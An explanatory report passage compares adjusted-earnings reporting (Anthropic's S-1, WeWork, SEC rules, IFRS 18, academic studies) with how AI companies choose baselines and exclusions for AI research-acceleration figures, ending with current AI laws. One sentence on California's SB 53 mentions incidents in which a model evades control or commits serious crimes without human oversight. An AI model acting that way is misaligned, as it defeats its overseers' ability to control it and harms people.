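Anthropic could also have chosen a more flattering method. It blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on the donation charges and on $5.0 billion of computing power rented under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. Its adjusted margin excluded the donations but not the computing. If it had called the short-term contracts temporary and excluded them too, the adjusted margin would have been about 44% instead of 15%.

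The adjustments turned Anthropic's first-half operating loss into a profit, but they did not exaggerate the company's improvement. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Anthropic's S-1* that the adjusted margin for the first half rose from minus 159% a year earlier to 10%. The GAAP operating margin rose from roughly minus 180% to minus 4% over the same period, a slightly larger gain.

Different figures can appear under the same name. Before the amended prospectus came out, Mowshowitz cited a Bloomberg report that put the adjusted margin for the third quarter at 11%. The later figure was 15%, a difference of about $700 million. Revenue had changed by less than $200 million. Final cost figures or a different list of exclusions could account for the rest, but a reader would need both calculations to know which.

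### Which loss to start from

Anthropic's GAAP net loss for the first half, after financing and other costs, was $80.7 billion, far more than $693 million. About $72.4 billion of that came from notes Anthropic had issued to raise money, which convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it would owe the noteholders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

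One company lost $80.7 billion because investors valued it more highly. Such a loss is a good reason to use adjusted figures, because it is almost useless for predicting next year's profit.

The starting point still affects how the adjustment looks. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) goes from the net loss straight to the adjusted profit of $1.62 billion, without giving the operating loss in between. Removing an accounting oddity reduces the net loss only to the operating loss. The last $2.3 billion, which turns that loss into a profit, comes from leaving out share pay and donations, and the case for that is much weaker. A reader who doesn't see the operating loss might think Anthropic was profitable apart from the oddity. An article in The Register, quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), gives all three figures and attributes the profit to the company's "own adjusted accounting".

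Anthropic also reports what it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by the cost of computing and infrastructure. It was about 0.4 in the first quarter of 2025, 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 in the third. The ratio leaves out salaries and all other costs, so it can look excellent while the company loses money, as happened in the third quarter. One advantage over adjusted profit is that both parts of the ratio come directly from the accounts.

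### WeWork's community adjusted EBITDA

The office-rental company WeWork took the method much further. When it sold bonds in April 2018, it gave buyers its own measure, called "community adjusted EBITDA". EBITDA, a common adjusted measure, is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (the last two spread the cost of long-lived assets over the years of their use). WeWork's version also left out marketing, general and administrative expenses, and the cost of developing and designing new locations.

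WeWork had a net loss of $933 million in 2017. Its more conventional adjusted EBITDA was a loss of $193 million, and its community adjusted EBITDA was a profit of $233 million.

An investor might reasonably want such a measure to judge whether a typical building earned more from its tenants than it cost to run, because a company with profitable buildings can eventually grow enough to cover its head-office costs. But the name suggested a profit for the whole business. WeWork also could not keep growing without marketing and new locations, so these were ordinary costs. In its 2019 prospectus, the company gave a similar measure the plainer name "contribution margin". It withdrew the offering that September after investors balked at its losses and governance, and filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

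### Do the excluded costs matter?

WeWork is an extreme case, so it is weak evidence of how most companies behave. In *GAAP Versus the Street* (2002), Mark Bradshaw and Richard Sloan compared GAAP earnings with "Street" earnings, the version that stock analysts follow, in US data from the mid-1980s to 1997. The two differed increasingly often and by growing amounts. Street earnings were usually higher, and share prices came to respond more to them than to GAAP earnings.

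A widening gap could be harmless if the excluded costs were truly one-off, in which case their size should not help predict later cash flows. *The Predictive Value of Expenses Excluded from Pro Forma Earnings* (Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman, 2003) found, using data from 1988 to 1999, that companies with larger exclusions went on to generate less cash. Their shares also did worse in the following years, which suggests that investors had given the excluded costs too little weight.

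Excluded "special items", such as restructuring charges and write-downs, had little predictive power. The main warning sign was the other exclusions, a mixed group that includes ordinary recurring expenses.

Both studies used earnings from a database of analysts' figures as a stand-in for the adjusted profits that companies published. This is a weakness because analysts often, but not always, make the same adjustments as the company.

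*Why Do Pro Forma and Street Earnings Not Reflect Changes in GAAP?* (Barth, Gow and Taylor, 2012) compares how managers and analysts treat share-based pay, the cost that Anthropic excludes. From the mid-2000s, US accounting rules required companies to count the value of employee stock options as an expense. Some managers and analysts then left it out of their adjusted figures. Managers tended to exclude it when this raised or smoothed profits or helped them reach a target, and their figures were no better at predicting performance. Analysts tended to exclude it when this improved predictions.

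Anthropic's additions have so far been a regular cost, at about 23%, 11% and 18% of revenue in the first three quarters of 2026. If a company stopped paying its staff partly in shares, it would have to pay them more cash. Paying in shares also costs existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company. The donation charges are more likely to vary, but an investor would need to know how long the matching programme will last before treating them as one-off.

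### Choosing last year's figure

A company can make the same earnings look better by choosing what to compare them with. Suppose a company earned $90 million this quarter and $100 million in the same quarter last year, $20 million of which came from selling a building. Compared with the full $100 million, profit has fallen by 10%. If the company reminds readers of the sale and compares with the remaining $80 million, profit has risen by 12.5%.

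Now suppose last year's $100 million already reflected a $20 million loss on a building. Mentioning the loss would raise the comparison figure to $120 million, so the company benefits from leaving it out.

Schrand and Walther (2000), in *Strategic Benchmarks in Earnings Announcements*, found that managers were more likely to remind readers of a gain on property from the year before than of a loss. Each reminder was accurate and useful, but managers gave them selectively, so nobody could have found the bias by checking a single announcement.

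### What goes in the headline

*Emphasis on Pro Forma versus GAAP Earnings in Quarterly Press Releases* (Bowen, Davis and Matsumoto, 2005) scored how prominently companies displayed adjusted and GAAP earnings, from the headline down to the tables at the end. Companies tended to give more prominence to whichever figure made them look better. They also gave more prominence to adjusted earnings when GAAP earnings had been a poor guide to their share price, as a company trying to inform investors would.

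Experiments make it easier to test whether placement changes what readers believe. In *The Effects of Pro Forma Earnings Disclosures* (2004), James Frederickson and Jeffrey Miller gave people an earnings announcement and asked them to value the shares. Some saw only GAAP earnings, and others also saw a higher pro forma figure. MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, valued the shares more highly if they had seen both figures, but professional analysts did not.

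Frederickson and Miller concluded that the pro forma figure influenced the students without their realising it, even though they saw the GAAP figure in either case, and that analysts were protected by having a set method for valuing a company. *Are Investors Influenced by Pro Forma Emphasis and Reconciliations in Earnings Announcements?* (Elliott, 2006) found in an experiment that ordinary investors reacted to the emphasis on the pro forma figure, not to its presence alone.

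Like the students, nearly all readers lack a set method for turning an AI acceleration figure, such as eight times as much code, into an estimate of progress.

### Executive pay

Managers can also benefit directly. *Why Do Large Positive Non-GAAP Earnings Adjustments Predict Abnormally High CEO Pay?* (Guest, Kothari and Pozen, 2022) studied large US companies in the S&P 500. Chief executives were paid more than their company's performance and other characteristics would predict when adjusted earnings were far above GAAP earnings.

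Boards often use adjusted earnings to set bonuses, so a generous definition can raise pay. But a board that rarely challenges its chief executive might approve both generous adjustments and high pay, without one causing the other. Either way, the people who choose the measure often have a stake in the result.

### The case for adjusted figures

Many researchers nevertheless think that adjusted earnings usually help investors. *Assessing the Relative Informativeness and Permanence of Pro Forma Earnings and GAAP Operating Earnings* (Bhattacharya, Black and colleagues, 2003) used 1,149 company press releases from 1998 to 2000 to avoid relying on analysts' versions of pro forma earnings. Share prices responded more to pro forma earnings than to GAAP operating earnings, and the pro forma figures were more likely to persist into later quarters.

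A strong price response is weak evidence on its own that an earnings measure is informative, since investors can also respond strongly to a misleading number. Persistence is better evidence, because a figure that stays similar from one period to the next is useful for forecasting, whatever the company's motives for reporting it.

The findings most relevant to Anthropic concern companies that are losing money. In *Non-GAAP Earnings Disclosure in Loss Firms* (2018), Edith Leung and David Veenman found that these companies' adjusted figures predicted future performance well, while their GAAP losses predicted it poorly. Companies whose adjustments turned a GAAP loss into a profit later did better, on average, than other loss-making companies, so these adjustments were informative even though they can look suspicious.

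Curtis, McVay and Whipple (2014) tested why companies adjust their earnings in *The Disclosure of Non-GAAP Earnings Information in the Presence of Transitory Gains*. Most exclusions raise adjusted profit, so a company might make them either to inform investors or to flatter its results. Excluding a one-off gain puts adjusted profit below GAAP profit, so a company would do it to inform investors but not to flatter its results. Many companies did exclude their gains, and Curtis and colleagues concluded that most meant to inform. A minority seemed to adjust only when it helped them.

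*Non-GAAP Reporting*, a 2018 research review by Black, Christensen and colleagues, similarly concludes that adjusted figures are informative on average but that some companies abuse them. This is compatible with the less favourable studies, because adjusted earnings can be a better guide than GAAP earnings and still be too high.

### Telling informing from flattering

Researchers cannot observe motives, so they look for patterns that one motive would produce and the other would not. They check whether excluded costs predict later cash flows, whether companies remove gains as readily as losses, and whether results land just past a target. The last check assumes that truly unusual costs should be about as common in companies that would have beaten the forecast anyway as in those that needed exclusions to beat it. Doyle, Jennings and Soliman (2013) applied this check in *Do Managers Define Non-GAAP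 Earnings to Meet or Beat Analyst Forecasts?* and found that companies did use exclusions to meet or beat analysts' forecasts.

Another approach is to compare a company's figure with one from someone with less to gain, as Barth and colleagues did when they compared managers' figures with analysts'. All of these methods need data from many companies or many years. They can show that exclusions lean in one direction across a market, but a single company can nearly always give a sensible reason for each of its own exclusions.

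### Four choices behind an acceleration figure

An AI company has to decide what to leave out of its acceleration figure. METR's estimate for Anthropic covered only well-specified tasks, and adding unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Leaving out low-value code would lower a figure for output per engineer. None of these decisions is wrong in itself. Based on the test that Curtis and colleagues used, a reader could ask whether the company applies the same rule when it makes the figure less flattering. For example, a company that drops a surprisingly weak model from its trend as atypical should also drop a surprisingly strong one.

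A company must also choose a baseline. When Anthropic moved the start of its fast period by one model in April, its estimated speed-up went from 1.86 to 4.28. Anthropic published both results, unlike the managers in Schrand and Walther's study. A company that published only one could defend it, and readers would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

Choosing which measure to lead with may matter most, because the measures differ so much. Anthropic's adjusted and GAAP margins for the first half were 14 percentage points apart. It also publicly reported an eightfold rise in code and, a few months later, a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Those two figures are further apart than most adjusted and GAAP profits. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure overstated productivity, but a warning may not be enough, since Frederickson and Miller's students were swayed by the higher number even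 with the lower one beside it.

Finally, a company chooses when to change its method. Between its February and August risk reports, Anthropic began to estimate the acceleration itself, which looks like an improvement. It also replaced the steep baseline in its safety policy with a much gentler one. That made the threshold easier to reach, which a company trying to avoid new safeguards would not want. But unless the company recalculates its old figures under the new method, readers can't tell how much of the difference between the old and new figures comes from the research and how much from the change of method.

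### Where the comparison fails

Adjusted earnings can be compared with a GAAP figure, but R&D acceleration has no standard equivalent. Nearly every study of earnings described here depends on the gap between a company's adjusted and GAAP figures. Bradshaw and Sloan measured how this gap grew, Doyle and colleagues used it to predict cash flows, and Guest and colleagues related it to pay. If Anthropic reports an acceleration of 1.9, readers have no standard figure to subtract to see how much the company's choices changed the result. Another estimate, such as 1.4, would also depend on the choices of whoever made it.

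Adjusted profits can also eventually be checked independently. If a company leaves out a recurring cost, it will still run short of cash or issue more and more shares, and investors will notice. Later AI models can show whether progress was as fast as a company forecast, but not how much of it was due to AI, because nobody can observe the same company doing the same research without AI.

Flattering acceleration figures are also harder to identify than flattering earnings figures. Higher profits almost always make a company look better, but a high acceleration figure can alarm regulators as well as attract investors. A researcher checking for bias therefore has to know the intended reader before deciding whether to look for overstatement or understatement.

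There is also far too little data for the usual tests. Bhattacharya and colleagues studied more than a thousand press releases, while Anthropic has published only a handful of acceleration estimates, several of them by different methods. Even if every AI company began reporting the same measure each quarter, it would take years to show whether their choices are biased in one direction.

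## What happened when regulators set rules for adjusted earnings

Until 2003, a listed American company could announce an adjusted profit without showing how it had calculated it from the GAAP figure. In late 1999, Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts told investors that its quarterly profit left out a one-time charge of $81.4 million. It did not disclose that the profit included a one-time gain of $17.2 million, without which the company would have missed analysts' forecasts. The SEC took action against the company in January 2002 under its general ban on misleading investors. The shares fell by roughly 10% on the day of the action, as Kolev, Marquardt and McVay note in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (2008).

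The rules that followed are the closest precedent for regulating acceleration figures, and researchers have measured some of their effects.

### What the American rules require

The SEC began with advice in December 2001, the week the energy company Enron went bankrupt. It warned that adjusted figures could mislead investors and suggested that companies explain in plain English how each figure differed from GAAP and by how much.

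Congress then made this compulsory. Section 401(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law in July 2002, ordered the SEC to write rules that prohibit misleading adjusted figures and require companies to reconcile any adjusted figures they publish with GAAP. The SEC responded with *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003), which has two main parts.

Regulation G applies to companies that have to file regular reports with the SEC, and it covers anything they make public, including press releases and webcasts. A company that gives an adjusted figure must also give the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a numerical reconciliation of the two. An executive who mentions an adjusted profit on a call can direct listeners to a reconciliation on the company's website. For forecasts, the company only has to provide the numbers it can get without unreasonable effort, but it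 must say what is missing and how much that probably matters.

Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K is stricter and covers documents filed with the SEC, including a prospectus. The company must present the GAAP figure at least as prominently as its own and explain why managers think their figure is useful to investors. It also may not:

- remove a cost from adjusted profit as "non-recurring, infrequent or unusual" if a similar cost arose in the past two years or is reasonably likely to arise in the next two
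- give an adjusted figure a title that readers could confuse with a GAAP title
- put adjusted figures on the face of its financial statements or in the notes to them.

Earnings press releases must meet the requirements on prominence and explanation, but they are not subject to the bans. The SEC had planned to make companies file the releases, which would have brought heavier liability and all of the bans. Companies objected that they would publish less, so the SEC settled for having them "furnish" the releases instead.

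The SEC expected compliance to be cheap, estimating that a junior accountant could prepare a reconciliation in half an hour. That estimate is plausible for earnings, because a company that calculates an adjusted profit starts from a GAAP figure and already has every line of the reconciliation.

These rules mostly don't apply to private companies until they file a prospectus. WeWork was private in 2018 when it showed bond buyers its "community adjusted EBITDA", as was Anthropic in August 2026 when it was reportedly telling prospective investors that its adjusted operating income was positive. Anthropic's prospectus two months later had to meet the stricter standard of Item 10(e).

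### How the SEC staff changed their advice

The rules have changed little since 2003, but the SEC's staff have reinterpreted them several times. Companies usually follow staff guidance even though it is not binding law, because the same staff review their filings.

In 2010 the SEC staff relaxed their approach. Many companies used adjusted figures in press releases but left them out of their filings because of the staff's restrictive advice from 2003, according to Deloitte's *Overview and History of the SEC's Guidance on Non-GAAP Measures and Metrics*. The staff worried that investors who relied on the filings were missing important information. They replaced 33 old answers with new ones, and explained that the ban on removing "non-recurring" costs applied to how a company described a cost. A company could therefore leave restructuring costs out of adjusted earnings every year, as long as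 it did not call them non-recurring.

By March 2016 the SEC's chief accountant, James Schnurr, was speaking of a "troubling increase" in the use of adjusted figures. Two months later the staff tightened their guidance. They listed several practices that could make an adjusted figure misleading even with a reconciliation:

- leaving out normal, recurring cash expenses that the business needs in order to operate
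- removing a charge this year but not a similar one last year, without explaining the change
- removing one-off charges but keeping one-off gains from the same period, as Trump Hotels had done
- replacing GAAP's rules on when to count revenue with the company's own.

According to Mondaq (2019), the staff also explained what "equal or greater prominence" meant, after publishing little about it in the previous 13 years. A company breaks the rule if it puts an adjusted profit in a headline without the GAAP figure, or gives the adjusted figure first. It also cannot call its adjusted profit a "record performance" without an equally prominent description of the GAAP result. In December 2018 the home security company ADT paid $100,000 to settle SEC charges that it had given adjusted figures too much prominence.

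The latest version of the guidance, the SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), which the staff last updated in December 2022, is stricter still. The staff now treat an operating expense as recurring even if it happens only occasionally and at irregular intervals. They object to misleading labels, such as "net revenue" for revenue minus some of the company's costs. They also consider some adjusted figures so misleading that even a detailed explanation of every adjustment cannot fix them.

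This guidance may explain why Anthropic did not exclude its expensive short-term computing contracts from adjusted profit. Computing is a cash expense that an AI company needs to operate, so the SEC's staff would probably have objected to excluding it. Stock-based pay uses no cash, so it does not match the staff's example of a misleading exclusion, and Anthropic can leave it out every quarter.

### Europe and the new international standard

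The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, has had guidelines on "alternative performance measures" since July 2016 that are similar to the American rules. A company should define each measure, label it accurately, reconcile it with the financial statements, explain why it is relevant and give figures for earlier periods. It should not display the measure more prominently than the standard figures. If it changes a definition, it should explain why and restate the earlier figures. ESMA warns that companies can rarely justify calling restructuring costs non-recurring.

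In most countries outside the US, listed companies follow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which for a long time did not define operating profit. The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the standards, looked at 100 companies and found that more than 60 reported an operating profit, calculated in at least nine different ways. Even after a reconciliation, figures from different companies might not be comparable.

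A new standard, IFRS 18, addresses both problems for financial years that begin in 2027 or later. It defines operating profit by sorting income and expenses into the same categories for every company. It also covers "management-defined performance measures", which are subtotals of income and expenses that a company uses in public, outside its financial statements, to give managers' view of its performance. The company must list all of these measures in a single note to its financial statements, explain how it calculates each one and why it is useful, and reconcile each with the nearest standard subtotal. It must also show how each adjustment in the reconciliation affects tax.

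IFRS 18 requires companies to put these reconciliations in the notes to their financial statements, so auditors will have to check them. The SEC took the opposite approach in 2003 and barred companies from putting adjusted figures in the notes, which keeps readers from mistaking an adjusted profit for an official one. Under IFRS 18, readers get more assurance that the calculation is right, but they might think the auditor approves of the measure itself, when the auditor may only have confirmed that the company followed its own definition.

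IFRS 18 does not affect Anthropic's accounts, because American companies report under GAAP. It also would not cover an acceleration figure, which is not a subtotal of income and expenses.

### Why the guidance on operating metrics matters for acceleration

Regulation G does not cover acceleration figures either. It excludes operating and statistical measures, such as unit sales or subscriber numbers, and ratios calculated only from those measures and GAAP figures. An eightfold rise in code per engineer involves no financial figures, so it is excluded. If Anthropic's revenue per employee uses GAAP revenue, it is excluded too, and the company has nothing to reconcile.

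Investors often rely on such measures, especially when a company is young. In January 2020 the SEC therefore published its *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis*, which covers "key performance indicators and metrics". Management's discussion and analysis, or MD&A, is the part of a filing in which managers explain the company's results and prospects. The guidance created no new rule. Mintz's *SEC Guidance on Key Performance Indicators and Metrics in MD&A* (2020) explains that the guidance is based on an existing rule, Item 303(a) of Regulation S-K, which requires a company to disclose any further information it believes readers need to understand its financial condition and results.

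According to KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020), a company that uses a metric in its MD&A should define it clearly, explain the calculation, and state why investors would find it useful and how managers use it. The company should also disclose important estimates and assumptions. If it changes its method, it should explain the change and consider recalculating the earlier figures, as Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Issues Guidance for Key Performance Metrics in MD&A* advises. It also needs internal controls to ensure the numbers are reliable.

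These requirements fit acceleration figures well. If Anthropic wrote in its MD&A that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, it would need to name the index and the baseline period, and probably to disclose that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks and included unreleased models. If it also credited 80% of the acceleration to AI, it should explain that this share was a judgement. Under the same requirements, it would have had to consider recalculating its earlier estimates when it replaced the steep baseline in its safety policy with a gentler one.

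The guidance applies to prospectuses as well as annual reports, because registration statements also contain MD&A. Faegre Drinker's *MD&A's Makeover, Part II* (2020) advised companies to consider it when preparing either. So it may already cover acceleration figures that an AI company gives to investors, though the SEC didn't write it with AI research in mind.

The guidance has limited reach, however. Anthropic put its warnings about acceleration in the risk factors, a different part of the prospectus, and gave no estimate there. A statement that the company has met a threshold may not count as a metric. The guidance also does not cover risk reports, system cards or interviews, where most of Anthropic's numbers appeared.

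Item 303 might also oblige a company to give a figure, because it requires managers to discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to affect results materially. If an AI company's strategy depends on AI speeding up its research, and its managers use an index to track that, an investor could argue that the index belongs in the MD&A. The company could answer that a general description is enough and that the index is a trade secret. The investor would have difficulty winning that argument because the guidance leaves much of this to the company's judgement.

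### SEC changes in 2025 and 2026

The SEC has not rewritten its rules on adjusted earnings or its guidance on operating metrics in the past two years, but it may do so soon. In January 2026 its chair, Paul Atkins, invited comments on all of Regulation S-K, which contains Item 10(e) and Item 303. Atkins said in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) that the aim was to have companies disclose material information without forcing them to disclose immaterial information. By May the staff were "well underway" in exploring amendments, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

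In May the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* explains that companies choosing this would still have to follow the rules on adjusted figures in their half-yearly reports. Many would probably still publish first- and third-quarter results in a press release. DLA Piper (2026) points out that Regulation G would apply to these releases too, but auditors would no longer have to review the underlying figures. A company could then reconcile an adjusted profit with a GAAP profit that no outsider had reviewed. The SEC has asked whether companies should have to file such releases instead of furnishing them.

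The proposal met considerable opposition, but in September Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) reported that final rules were widely expected soon. In November the SEC also proposed to simplify the rules on disclosing executive pay. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Item 10 or Item 303 among the amended provisions.

### Fewer adjusted figures and smaller exclusions

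Most of the research on these rules compares company reports from before and after the SEC's actions of 2001 to 2003. Marques (2006), in *SEC interventions and the frequency and usefulness of non-GAAP financial measures*, read the earnings press releases of 361 S&P 500 companies from those three years. The first year fell mostly before the SEC's warning, the second after the warning, and the third after Regulation G. Companies published adjusted figures significantly less often after the SEC intervened, even after Marques controlled for other known reasons for publishing them. Smaller companies, which the sample excluded, may have reacted differently.

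Heflin and Hsu (2008), in *The impact of the SEC's regulation of non-GAAP disclosures*, covered many more companies by using analysts' versions of earnings instead of press releases. After the regulation, they found modest declines in how often companies excluded costs and in how often their published earnings met or beat forecasts. The exclusions also became smaller. The decline in meeting forecasts suggests that some companies had been using exclusions to meet them and stopped.

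Share prices also became less closely related to whether earnings beat the forecast. Investors may have become more sceptical of adjusted profits, or the figures may have become less informative because some honest companies stopped publishing them. The first explanation would suggest that the rules helped, and the second that they didn't.

Companies also changed how prominently they displayed adjusted figures after the SEC intervened, according to Bowen, Davis and Matsumoto's study of press releases. But the 2003 rule was not enough, and in 2016 and again in 2022 the SEC's staff had to spell out what prominence meant. Deloitte's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics* lists prominence among the topics the SEC focuses on when it comments on filings. It quotes one comment in which the SEC told a company to put its GAAP results first, after the company had discussed its adjusted EBITDA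 before its net loss.

The 2016 guidance should be easier to evaluate than the 2003 rules, because it did not coincide with a market crash or a wave of scandals. But SEC chair Mary Jo White and other officials had also warned companies of enforcement and further rules, according to the National Law Review. A change in reporting after May 2016 could therefore be due to those warnings as much as to the guidance itself.

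### Better exclusions and relabelled costs

How often companies publish adjusted figures is a crude measure of whether a rule worked, because a rule that stopped every company from publishing them would also remove the useful ones. Kolev and colleagues instead tested whether companies had become better at choosing which costs to leave out. They used 104,954 quarterly observations of 7,904 companies, from the 13 quarters before and the 13 quarters after mid-2001, when the SEC's concern became public.

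Like Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman, Kolev and colleagues judged excluded costs by how well those costs predicted later results. A one-off cost should not predict later results. If a cost recurs in full every quarter, each dollar excluded should be followed by about four dollars of further costs over the next year. Kolev and colleagues estimated the actual amount with a regression that controlled for the company's size, age, growth and other characteristics.

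Before the SEC intervened, each dollar of excluded costs predicted 55 cents of further costs over the next four quarters, compared with 24 cents afterwards. On average, companies were now excluding costs that were much closer to one-off.

The average hides two opposite changes. Kolev and colleagues separated "special items", such as restructuring charges, from all other exclusions. They also repeated the analysis with only the 2,126 companies that had data for at least 22 of the 26 quarters. The table shows how much each dollar left out changed the prediction for the next year's operating profit:

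| Costs left out | All companies, before | All companies, after | Companies with nearly complete data, before | Companies with nearly complete data, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exclusions | −$0.55 | −$0.24 | −$0.29 | −$0.22 |
| Special items | +$0.56 | +$0.27 | +$0.25 | +$0.04 |
| Other exclusions | −$1.73 | −$1.07 | −$1.13 | −$0.72 |

Other exclusions clearly improved, though they still contained many recurring costs, while special items got worse. At first, a dollar of special items predicted higher future profits, perhaps because a company that pays to close a factory saves money later. After the SEC intervened, it predicted a much smaller increase, which is what we would expect if companies had begun to classify ordinary expenses as special items. With a different set of control variables, a dollar of special items went from predicting almost no change in profit to predicting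 a fall of 20 cents.

A company can shift costs in this way and its reconciliation will still add up. Suppose it has $100 million of GAAP profit after $10 million of ordinary severance pay. Adding the severance back gives an adjusted profit of $110 million, whether the company labels it as severance or includes it in a "restructuring charge". But investors are more likely to accept the adjustment as a restructuring charge, because they can recognise severance as a normal cost. Auditors are also less likely to insist on a correction when GAAP profit is unaffected.

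Some companies have made adjustments that regulators would not accept. In March 2023 the technology services company DXC paid $8 million to settle SEC charges that it had wrongly classified tens of millions of dollars of expenses as merger and integration costs, which it left out of its adjusted profit. DXC had published reconciliations of its adjusted figures throughout the period.

In the group with nearly complete data, the improvement in all exclusions, from 29 cents to 22, is too small to distinguish from chance, though both of the underlying changes are still statistically significant. Among companies that remained in the data, the worsening of special items therefore seems to have cancelled much of the improvement in other exclusions.

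### Did the rules cause the improvement?

Researchers can't easily isolate the effect of the SEC's rules because much else changed around the same time. Technology shares had collapsed, the US had gone through a recession, and scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom had damaged investors' trust in company accounts. Besides regulating adjusted earnings, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made executives certify their financial statements, changed who could sit on audit committees and required companies to report on their internal controls. Any of these changes could have made managers more careful.

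The new rules also applied to nearly all listed American companies at once, so researchers had no similar group of unaffected companies for comparison. Kolev and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 26 quarters before their main data began, from late 1991 to early 1998, and found no improvement, which makes a slow, steady trend an unlikely explanation. But that period had no comparable crash or scandals. They also got similar results after excluding 2001 and 2002, so the improvement was not just due to the most turbulent years.

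Another complication was a 2002 change in accounting rules. Companies had previously recorded goodwill, the premium they pay when buying another business, as an expense spread over many years, and many left this recurring expense out of adjusted profit. When the standard setters abolished this expense, companies had one fewer recurring cost to exclude, so their exclusions would have looked better even if the SEC had done nothing. But Kolev and colleagues found the same improvement among companies that had no goodwill.

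The dot-com collapse may have changed which companies were in the data. Of the 6,468 companies in the earlier period, 1,832, or more than a quarter, do not appear in the later one. The companies with nearly complete data were older and made losses less often, and their exclusions were already better at the start. If many young companies that left out ordinary costs went bankrupt or were taken over, the average would have improved even if no surviving company changed its behaviour. That would also explain why the overall improvement nearly disappears among companies that stayed in the data.

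The best evidence that the rules mattered comes from 28 companies, identified by Kolev and colleagues, that regularly excluded costs before the SEC intervened and never did so afterwards. Each dollar these companies had excluded predicted $1.71 of further costs, compared with 41 cents at other companies. In a sample of their old press releases, the researchers could work out the difference between adjusted and GAAP earnings in only 55% of cases, compared with 71% for similar companies. Companies that have been hiding ordinary costs lose the most when they have to publish a reconciliation, so they should be the first to stop excluding costs. However, the group is small, and some of the companies may have stopped because they had less to exclude after the boom.

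The relabelling of costs also suggests that the rules affected behaviour. Special items were least trustworthy at the companies that had cut back most on other exclusions. Pressure from the SEC explains why these companies would give up one kind of exclusion and start to misuse the other. A recession might lead a company to record more restructuring charges, but it does not easily explain that switch.

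The staff loosened its guidance in 2010, which allows a rough test in the other direction. If the earlier restrictions had held companies back, adjusted figures should have become more common afterward, and by 2016 Schnurr was complaining that they had. But the increase can't be attributed to the 2010 guidance alone, because the stock-option rule of the mid-2000s had also given companies a large new cost to exclude.

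### Why the figures still aren't comparable

No American rule requires companies to calculate adjusted profit the same way. Regulation G requires each company to show how it got from the GAAP figure to its own, but leaves the choice of adjustments largely to the company. The SEC's staff accept that adjusted measures are not always comparable between companies. For example, they note that free cash flow, a popular measure of the cash left after investment, has no uniform definition.

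Real estate is an exception. Accounting rules make property companies record a large depreciation expense on their buildings, even when the buildings are gaining value. The industry's trade association therefore defined a measure called "funds from operations", which leaves that expense out. SEC staff accept the association's definition and let companies report the measure per share. Companies can also publish their own versions if those versions meet the usual rules, so investors still have to check which one they are reading.

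In this case the property industry itself made companies' figures comparable, which was easier because property companies have similar costs and the main adjustment was obvious. AI companies have no agreed definition of adjusted profit. To compare Anthropic's adjusted margin with a rival's, an investor will have to add or remove costs in the two companies' reconciliations until both adjust for the same items.

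## Requiring a common definition of acceleration

Property companies could agree on funds from operations because they all started from the same kind of accounts and removed the same cost. AI companies have no shared figure to start from, so a rule on acceleration would have to create one. Lorica lists "what counts as AI-driven self-improvement" among the regulatory questions that METR's findings have made more pressing, and lawmakers have so far left that definition to the companies.

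### What AI law requires now

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Most of its requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

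Each of these developers must publish a safety framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company whose framework included an acceleration threshold would therefore have to explain a new baseline, but would not have to recalculate its earlier figures.

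Developers also send the state summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months, but these need not include an acceleration figure either. They cover catastrophic risk, which the law limits to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Fast research might make such an incident more likely, but it is not one itself. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law.

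SB 53 bans large developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their own frameworks. A statement by Anthropic that it has not reached its acceleration threshold may fall outside this ban, because the threshold is in the company's voluntary policy, which it keeps separate from its legal compliance documents.

New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), closely follows California's law in its rules on frameworks, internal-use summaries and misleading statements, but fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

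Like SB 53, the RAISE Act doesn't define a measure of acceleration. But it lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services add reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, so the office could require an acceleration figure without a new law. In California, a state department will review SB 53's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers.

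Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The July 2025 version lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when looking for large-scale risks. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, but the code does not define a measure of how fast research is moving.

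### What a definition must fix

A definition has to specify the output it measures, the baseline, the date, whether unreleased models count, how to calculate AI's share, and whether the pace is observed or expected.

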